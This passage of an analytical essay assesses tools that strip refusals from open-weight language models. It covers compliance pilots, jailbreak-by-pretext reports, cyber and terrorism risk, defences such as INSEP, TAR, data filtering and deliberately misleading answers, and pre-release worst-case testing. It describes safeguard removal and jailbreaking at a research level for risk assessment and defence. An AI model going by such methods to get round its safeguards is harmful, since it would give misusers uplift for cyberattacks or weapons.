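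Two of the 27 models were stripped models that anyone could download from public hubs, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across the pilot, changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. A misuser can therefore get more compliance from ordinary models by lying about the purpose, but still much less than from a stripped model.

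Two stripped models are a very small sample. Hadley gave no compliance rates for the original versions, so the pilot does not show how much the stripping changed them. The 89 and 100 per cent figures measure compliance, not accuracy. The threshold for counting a model among the fifteen was also low, since one qualifying response out of about 90 was enough.

Hadley regards the results as a lower bound because the testers asked each question once and used no follow-ups or jailbreaks. That view is reasonable for the ordinary models, but the limited questioning matters less for the stripped ones, which had almost no refusals left to overcome.

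The web-search comparison shows what the models add, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from removal tools. If a model with its safeguards intact gives useful help to anyone who claims to be a researcher, that help belongs in the baseline for measuring what the tool adds.

### Compared with tricking a closed model

Someone who wants to misuse AI could also try to jailbreak a closed model. Closed models are usually more capable, and their users need no special hardware. But the company running the model can record every request, and even an attacker who succeeds may later find that the company has exposed their methods and targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon". He thinks this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents.

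The appeal of a stripped open model depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models of 2026 had cyber skills about as good as those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

One of the two was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because AISI has fewer such tests. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it matched.

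The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was close to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and close to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability. The table compares GLM-5.2 with the stronger closed models of mid-2026. The first test measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, and the second measures how many hacking puzzles it solves.

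| Model | Building attacks (% of goals reached) | Hacking puzzles (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI switched off the closed models' added safeguards to measure their full ability. Someone jailbreaking the public versions would probably get less from them than these scores suggest, so the practical gap for someone misusing the models is smaller than the table shows.

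Private companies rated GLM-5.2 more highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry had each found it on a par with leading American models. According to SC Media UK, Semgrep urged caution about its result because it came from one run on one data set and covered one class of flaw. The official tests deserve more weight because they are broader.

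The gap may have narrowed again since then. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights within about two weeks. According to Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one general index but trailed it by about 20 points on a science benchmark.

An open model with its safeguards removed therefore gives a misuser roughly the capabilities that closed models had six months earlier, without a provider supervising its use. That lag can matter a great deal for difficult attacks, but it hardly matters for convincing scam messages, which models have been able to write for years.

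### Compared with a model that barely refuses

Some open models will help with dangerous work before anyone edits them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much this varies between subjects.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the time when given 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage. Public jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones.

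Safeguards hardly got in the way of AISI's testers either. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. According to Axios, some only had to say they wanted to protect their own company.

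A removal tool would therefore add almost nothing to GLM-5.2 for someone building software attacks. It could add more for someone with questions about biology. For openly malicious requests, the benefit depends on the user's skill, since a skilled attacker can describe the work in neutral terms and a less skilled one may not know how. CAISI did not test a version with the safeguards removed, so these effects have not been measured directly. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

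### Compared with older methods and finished copies

The methods that tools like Heretic replaced, fine-tuning and hand-tuned abliteration, were already cheap by 2024, but they were little use to people who could not program. Such tools therefore increase the number of people who can remove a model's safeguards, although many of those people could have downloaded a copy with them already removed.

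As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people would misuse an uncensored model if they had one. Suppose also that 2 per cent of them could remove a model's safeguards without an automated tool, and 40 per cent could with one.

If nobody shares uncensored models online, the tool raises the number of people who can get one from 200 to 4,000, an increase of 3,800.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of the 10,000 people can already find and download a model with its safeguards removed, whether or not they have the skill to remove them. Those 9,000 people don't need the tool. Of the other 1,000, 20 could strip a model without the tool and 400 could with it, so the tool adds only 380 people.

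In general, if s is the share who can strip a model and c is the share who can get a copy, the number of people with access to an uncensored model is

10,000 × [1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)]

The figure of 380 assumes that the ability to find a copy and the ability to run the tool are independent. They may not be, since people who cannot find a copy may also struggle with the tool. The tool would add nobody if none of the 1,000 people without a copy could run it, and 1,000 if all of them could run it but could not have stripped a model by hand.

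A more serious problem is that the example assumes the copies would exist without the tool, when the tool may have been used to make them. Suppose that hand-made copies alone would have reached only 30 per cent of these people, and that uploads made with the tool raised this to 90 per cent. Without the tool, 3,000 people would have had a copy and 140 of the rest could have removed a model's safeguards themselves, or 3,140 in total. With the tool, the total is 9,400.

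| Situation | Access without the tool | Access with the tool | Added by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares copies | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| 90% can get a copy either way | 9,020 | 9,400 | 380 |
| The tool raises access to copies from 30% to 90% | 3,140 | 9,400 | 6,260 |

Of those 6,260 people, 5,880 would gain access even if none of the 10,000 ran the tool themselves, because a few uploaders would run it and share the modified models. Withdrawing the tool later would not remove those copies.

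The added risk probably differs between old and new models. Thousands of uncensored models were already on Hugging Face in the summer of 2025, before Heretic appeared, so the tool can't have given many more people access to uncensored versions of models that were popular then. For models released since, the bottom row may be closer to the truth, because people have made so many of the new uncensored copies with Heretic. But some of those people would have edited the models by hand without it, and nobody has measured how many.

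The example counts people with access, but the expected harm also depends on how likely each of them is to act and how much the model helps. Someone who needs the tool may also be less dangerous than someone who could already remove a model's safeguards without it, if skill with computers goes along with the ability to carry out a complicated crime.

### Terrorism

Hadley thinks stripped models pose a serious terrorist threat. Sceptics, including Andrew Glazzard and colleagues, argue that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, accessible and simple, and that AI will make them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Hadley accepts almost all of that reasoning but argues that a stripped open-weight model on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist technology by the sceptics' own criteria, because it is cheap, simple and hard to detect.

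Hadley also thinks the comparison with a search engine leaves out how people radicalise themselves. Unlike a search engine, which returns documents, a chatbot can correct a misunderstanding, help to choose a target and talk someone out of their doubts. Each response may add little, but the effect can build up over a long conversation. This is plausible, but the pilot used single questions, so it could not test the idea.

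No model yet combines all the qualities that Hadley's argument relies on. Models that run on a cheap computer are small and often get difficult things wrong, while those that could help most with a weapon need a server that few people own. Hosted services let people use larger models without owning a server, but customers give up some of the secrecy that makes a private model attractive. Hadley also concedes that organisations are slow to adopt AI, and that terrorist groups are not obviously quicker than others. The argument is therefore more convincing for lone individuals who want encouragement and basic planning help, which a modest model can give, than for sophisticated weapons.

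### Cyberattacks

In early October 2026, more than a month after the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched much of the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw little public evidence that much had changed. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skills, and some commentators had predicted disaster if such a model ever became public. Lambert argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, cyberattacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine".

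Within weeks there was a rush of serious security flaws in widely used software, which people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry would have to change how it handled software. Lambert also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse.

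Lambert's remaining defence is that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find an attack that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website in Firefox. A criminal would still have to set up the site and get people to visit it, which is a real obstacle to attacking a particular victim but a modest one for criminals who already run scam websites.

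A month without visible disaster is weak evidence of safety, because victims often discover an attack late and may never learn which model the attacker used. After intruders broke into its systems, Hugging Face, which runs the largest model hub, could not tell whether the intruders' AI agents had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). For the same reason, it is unclear whether open models caused the troubles in October. Neither month provides much evidence about removal tools in particular, since an attacker may not need one if a model already helps.

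Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before they release it. In Saxe's view, defenders also have more to gain because they are currently losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Saxe adds that attackers had access to AI for years without the revolution in crime that people had predicted.

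Hugging Face's experience after the break-in supports part of this. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. They used the original model, so the case shows the value of open weights and weak refusals more than that of removal tools. But if GLM-5.2 had refused as firmly as the closed models, the staff would have had good reason to want a version with its safeguards removed.

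Saxe's optimism is harder to apply to organisations with little money or staff for security. More defenders overall do not help a small clinic whose defences are out of date. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that such organisations have relied on not being worth an attacker's time, and that cheap AI undermines this assumption. They may invest in better defences, but probably only after attackers have done substantial damage.

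Saxe's essay on GLM-5.2 is also hard to reconcile with the view that there is little cause for alarm. Saxe writes that the model removes serious friction for attackers, who could now run a capable agent in private and "trivially" train away its refusals. In both essays, Saxe recommends getting better tools to defenders quickly. That may well be the best response, but it implies that the risk has risen. Attackers' lack of skill may be limiting that risk for now. Baker told Axios that many of the AI-made attacks seen so far were not very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI at scale had not caught up with their desire to do so.

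### Concentrated power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, defends unrestricted models on different grounds, arguing that a few companies should not decide what everyone else's AI may say. Weidmann also argues that the powerful will entrench themselves if they alone have models without restrictions.

People with no connection to removal tools share part of this concern. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that developers of closed models decide unilaterally what behaviour is acceptable, while open models let others decide differently. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute called preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly objects that the restrictions on Mythos leave control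 of AI with a few powerful companies.

These arguments mainly support publishing weights and letting people adapt them, and give less support to removing every refusal at once. But selective edits like the one by Hadetskyi and colleagues still require expertise, so users without it may have to choose between keeping all of a company's restrictions and removing them all.

It is also unclear how much removal tools spread power. They do not change who can afford to train a large model, and an uncensored model exists only because some company chose to publish the original. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identified a key gap in the evidence on how open-weight releases affect market concentration. Hadley, by contrast, argues that if small groups can now do things that used to take an intelligence service, some of the groups that benefit will be violent.

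### Whether "it was already possible" still holds

Arditi and colleagues were right in 2024 that fine-tuning could already remove refusals. But marginal risk also depends on whether most people can do this, not just experts. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable marginal risk in the case of sexual images, even though Photoshop had existed for decades, largely because the models let non-experts make images that had previously required skill.

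Automated removal tools add little risk when the misuser is an expert, when a suitable copy with its safeguards removed is already online, or when the original model would have helped anyway. They add more when someone who can install software but not edit weights wants a model that nobody has stripped yet, or when the stripped copies people download would not exist without the tools. How many people these cases cover is unknown, because nobody has run the necessary experiment with novices or measured how many copies exist only because of the tools.

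Another weakness of the reply is that the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If they choose the riskiest available models, each release may seem to add little risk, however much the total has risen. Some companies' safety policies go further and let them weaken their own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse when other people's lives are at stake.

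Risk from removal tools can build up in the same way. If the share of people able to strip a model rises from 2 to 40 per cent through ten equal improvements, each improvement adds only 3.8 percentage points. Now that Heretic is public, a slightly better tool would add very little risk beyond what Heretic already adds. Officials who compared each new tool only with the last one could find every step acceptable and never assess the total change since 2023.

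## Whether safeguards can be made to survive removal

Developers could reduce the risk from removal tools by releasing models that withstand them better. Ordinary refusal training has not achieved this, since newer models are not consistently harder to strip of safeguards than older ones. Researchers are therefore trying two other approaches, which are to make refusals harder to remove and to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model so that someone who removes the refusals gains little.

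Neither can offer complete protection. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal harder. The defence also has to stop the most capable uploaders, not just beginners, because one skilled person can publish a copy without safeguards for everyone else to use.

### Training refusals to withstand an edit

Several defences are designed to make refusals depend less on the single internal feature that abliteration suppresses. Extended-refusal training spreads the refusal signal across many words of a response. According to Young, abliteration lowered refusal rates by at most 10 per cent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary models.

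Another approach is to suppress the refusal feature at random during training and train the model to refuse anyway, so that it learns to rebuild its refusals. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with after someone has attacked its safeguards. Young reports that this training cut attack success by about 95 per cent. A similar method, ReFAT, cut it from 53 to 10 per cent on Llama-3-8B.

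All three results predate Heretic, so none of them shows how a defence performs against it. Two teams have since tested defences against Heretic.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared their own defence with six earlier ones on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Their defence adds a decoy signal to the model, so that a tool removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. They attacked each defended model with a simple abliteration edit and with a 200-trial Heretic search, keeping the most successful trial. They also gave the defended models 250 harmless requests that look harmful, to check for needless refusals. The table leaves out two defences whose models wrote degraded text after the search.

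| Defence | Success of simple edit (%) | Success of automated search (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| Decoy signal | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |

All five defences look excellent when tested only against the simple edit. The automated search made ReFAT and LAT almost useless, even though both had made the model refuse many harmless requests. The other three held up much better. But when Muhamed and colleagues adapted their attack to each of the four defences they compared, including RepBend and a version of their own, its highest success rate against each was between 58 and 75 per cent.

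A developer could add the decoy defence to a finished model in about two minutes on one data-centre graphics card, while the trained defences take between one and 15 hours. The decoy defence kept the success rate of simple edits below 10 per cent on six model families, but the team ran the automated search on only one model.

*INSEP*, by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan (2026), describes a defence that trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the feature that abliteration removes. This leaves less of a difference for a tool to find. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They tested more widely, comparing the defence with six published ones on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five kinds of attack, including Heretic.

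On Qwen2.5-7B, a Heretic search raised the undefended model's harm score to 0.847 on a scale from 0 to 1. With INSEP the score was 0.171. With ReFAT it was 0.847, the same as with no defence, which agrees with the result on Llama. Circuit breakers had worked fairly well on Llama but scored 0.909 on Qwen, so a defence that protects one model may do nothing for another.

INSEP's result is the most encouraging so far against automated search, but its developers ran the test themselves. Their attack prompts largely overlapped with those they used to train the defence, and they did not try an attacker who optimises an edit against the defended model. They describe INSEP as making one stage of an attack harder, not as making removal impossible.

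### Resisting further training

Neither of those studies tested whether the defences survive fine-tuning. If a model resists abliteration but not fine-tuning, an expert can still remove its safeguards cheaply and easily.

Some defences target fine-tuning instead. The best known is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives. The original tests used up to 26 attack set-ups, most of them with 500 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after processing a small batch of examples. TAR resisted many of these attacks, but was less reliable against kinds of attack that its developers had not simulated.

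Defences of this type did worse in later tests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the success rate of attacks on them from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when outsiders test these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps.

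*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences against tampering. Every model's safeguards failed. For each of nine attacks on each model, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and picked the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10 per cent. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74.

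TAR did best of the five defences, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But it also cut the model's exam score from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Most of these models had no more than 8 billion parameters. Shorter searches on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as successful, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

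### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge, so a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious will still not give a reliable answer when asked how to do it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

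O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology that serves as a safer stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46 per cent right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model did not see the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

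The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breakers, the main defence they used for comparison.

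This is a much stronger result than any for refusals, but the retraining still took only about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 per card-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think getting good training material is harder. Creating WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of a barrier this is.

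Filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract came with the question, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model answered well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

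This weakness matters because many chatbots can now search the web. But a person who has found the right paper already has much of what they need, so the model adds less than if it could answer without the paper. A model with no background in a subject may also be worse at choosing what to search for, as a human novice is. Casper and colleagues find this intuitive but know of no direct test on large models.

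The experiment has other limits. The models were small and had no chat training, and the unfiltered version scored only about 50 per cent on the standard WMDP-Bio test when the researchers stopped training it. That test is multiple-choice, so it cannot show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Filtering may also be harder to get right in large commercial models. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggest that success depends on details that developers seldom publish.

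A developer also has to filter the data before training starts, so filtering cannot protect models that are already public. A developer who finds a gap in the filter may have to retrain the model from the beginning.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. Facts about how particular viruses spread are an example. A company can filter them out and still sell a model that writes good emails and computer programs. Some biologists would lose a useful tool, but most customers would not notice.

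Hacking skill is much harder to isolate. A model has to recognise a flaw in a program to repair it, and an attacker needs the same ability. A developer could remove published attack code and hacking tutorials from the training data, but a model that understands programming and networks well might work out much of their content. Removing the programming texts too would make the model much worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

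In Carleo and colleagues' study, for example, the edited models needed little more than ordinary programming skill to add a database flaw to safe programs. A filter that removed all discussion of attacks would probably not have prevented this.

Filtering also does little about general behaviour such as writing scam messages or abusive stories, which takes ordinary language skills rather than a small body of facts that could be left out. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. Filtering therefore suits a few dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, and most current uses of uncensored models are not among them.

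### Making a stripped model unreliable

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) instead assumes that someone will succeed in removing the refusals. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained models to behave normally until their refusals are removed and then to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous requests. An attacker who cannot tell which answers are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

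Russinovich showed how a model can learn to do this by training one to produce a harmless marker phrase while a simulated attack suppressed its refusals. On new prompts, the model produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of responses before a real attack and 99.98 per cent afterwards. Ordinary training had the opposite result, with the phrase appearing in 78 per cent of responses before the attack and 0.14 per cent afterwards.

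The full defence met its targets on seven of eight models. On those seven, a judge model found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 per cent of answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for stripped models without the defence. On one of the seven, an attacker who put in more work still recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the test requests, and the share was considerably higher for some of the others.

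The defence also assumes that the attacker has no other source of correct answers and that no unprotected copy of the model is public. Wrong instructions for handling dangerous chemicals can hurt people, and Russinovich says that safe use would need closer control over what the false answers contain. The false answers might also mislead safety researchers who remove a model's safeguards to test it. O'Brien and colleagues tried a simpler version, mixing false biology documents into the training text, and found that it worked no better than filtering alone.

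### How to measure durability

Claims that a safeguard is "robust" mean little without details of the attacker's computing budget (such as one data-centre card for 24 hours), skill and training material. They also need a limit on how much ability the model may lose in the attack. When Hossain and colleagues dropped that limit, one attacked model scored high for harmfulness even though its exam score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may be too badly damaged to help anyone.

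Damage can make a defence look better than it is as well. A model that produces gibberish will get a low harm score. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine three measures:

(1 − average harm) × lowest quality measure × share of exam score kept

The quality measures are the share of responses that are coherent, the share that answer the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. AMRA, a defence that disguises the refusal signal, had an average harm score of 0.063 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly better than INSEP's 0.075. But only 53 per cent of its responses answered the question, and it kept only 85 per cent of the original exam score. The totals are:

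- INSEP: 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87
- AMRA: 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.85 ≈ 0.42
- No defence: 0.496 × 0.949 × 1 ≈ 0.47

By this measure, a developer would do better to use no defence than to use AMRA on this model.

Testers also need to try several kinds of attack, because a defence often stops only the kind its developers had in mind. In Young's study, one kind of edit left a model refusing about as often as before, but another kind worked. An auditor who tried only the first would have concluded that the model resisted removal. A real attacker can choose the best method, so the highest harm score across all attacks is more informative than the average. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, counting only the worst attack lowered the combined score by 7 per cent for INSEP and by 36 per cent on average.

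Chance matters for the same reason. If one run of a removal tool defeats a defence 20 per cent of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably see the tool fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). Training the defence also involves chance, so Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times and ran most of their attacks three times on each version.

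The judges should be independent of both the attack and the defence, so testers should not rely on the phrase count that guided the search. Young's minimum audit includes human checks on a sample of labels, at least two judge models, two kinds of edit, two or more runs of each, test requests from several sources, and results at more than one limit on how far an edit may change the model. Most published claims of durability are incomplete by this standard.

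### Automated search as a defender's test

Such an audit used to require an expert to tune each attack by hand. A developer can now run the same automated search an attacker would use, and repeat it on every new version of a model before release. In Young's study, a single search on a medium-sized model cost a few dollars in computing, so even a small company could afford dozens. But Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes.

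Because automated searches are cheap to run, defences should also be held to a higher standard of evidence. When attacks were tuned by hand, a failed attack might only have meant that the tester chose poor settings or gave up early, and developers of defences had little incentive to keep looking for better settings. ReFAT's failure under an automated search shows that a weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

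Defenders can also use search to improve their defences. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of five defences with different settings, and this raised the combined scores of most of the defences by up to 0.32. But a defence tuned against a weak attack may protect only against that attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened form of retraining, and the harm score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength retraining, every tuned defence they tried still had a harm score of at least 0.82.

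A developer who tunes a defence against Heretic could end up with a model that resists Heretic but few other attacks. One remedy is to reserve some kinds of attack for the final test only. Outside testers should choose those attacks if possible, since the developer has a reason to pick ones that will fail.

Even then, a search that fails to remove the safeguard within the stated budget shows only that this search, with these methods, found nothing, while one that succeeds shows that the safeguard is inadequate. Tools also improve after a model's release, so a later test may reveal a weakness that the developer can no longer fix in existing copies.

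## What the tools mean for decisions to release weights

Developers cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and no defence has yet withstood every kind of attack. A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore consider what the model could do without its refusals. The US government's evaluators accept that safeguards can be bypassed. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, wrote about GLM-5.2 that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust the safeguards are.

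### Judging a release by the stripped model

This doesn't mean that developers should stop publishing weights, because many models cannot do much damage even without their safeguards. For example, a small model that knows little about viruses poses about the same biological weapons risk whether its refusals are weak or strong. But if a model has dangerous abilities, a high refusal rate in the developer's own tests is a poor reason to publish its weights.

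After removing a model's refusals, an attacker can also train it further, connect it to a search engine or give it hacking software. The result may be more dangerous than the original model with only its refusals removed, so the developer needs to know about the most dangerous version that a capable person could make on a realistic budget.

Refusals still have some value after release, because many people who misuse AI are not very determined. Someone who angrily asks for help writing a threatening message may drop the idea when the model refuses. Also, most people use open-weight models through an app or website and never handle the weights.

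How much the removal of safeguards matters depends on the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model for help with something harmful. When it refuses, 800 give up and 200 look for a copy without safeguards. If all 1,000 wanted to send abusive messages, refusals would prevent about 80 per cent of the harm. If they wanted to build a biological weapon, most of the 800 would probably have failed anyway, and nearly all the danger would come from the other 200. A developer can fairly count refusals as protection against common harms that take little effort, but should count them as almost no protection against rare, catastrophic ones.

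### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained it to stop refusing, and then to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to the web, and the hacking training used puzzles like those in competitions for security professionals.

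OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with existing models. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of danger in both biology and cybersecurity under its own safety policy. Compared with the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, it might add slightly to the biological abilities that anyone could download, but it didn't advance them substantially. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the original model.

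The comparison with o3 is more useful than the one with other open models because it uses a fixed level of danger, whereas the other gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger open model. The study covered only two fields, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, although outside experts reviewed its method. The study is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, because removing gpt-oss's safeguards doesn't invalidate it.

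Few other developers seem to have done the same. Casper and colleagues knew of no other such test on a leading open-weight model. In July 2026 Hadley wrote that no major laboratory publishing open weights had shown whether its newest models could withstand an attempt to remove their refusals. The British and American institutes evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that month. According to Hadley, they tested the version Moonshot was running for customers, which reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks.

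### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them this was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

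Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The training also made it much better at exploiting them. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, and Z.ai reported scores of 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. The company had not intended such a large increase, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (The Batch, DeepLearning.AI, August 2026). Both models have the same base, so the whole improvement came from the later stages of training. A developer who had tested GLM-5.2 and assumed that an update would be about as dangerous would have greatly underestimated the risk.

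During the delay, vetted security partners evaluated the model, and customers could pay to use it through Z.ai's own service, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai described three layers of protection: software that screened risky requests, software that monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded file. Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, which it can enforce only on its own service.

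Z.ai published the weights at the end of August. On 31 August, the start-up Abliteration released a version with the safeguards removed, so they lasted a few days at most despite the extra work on them.

The two weeks may have been more useful to the security partners, who could look for flaws in important software before attackers could download the model. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Anthropic had allowed defenders much more time, giving them restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

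### How capable GLM-5.3 turned out to be

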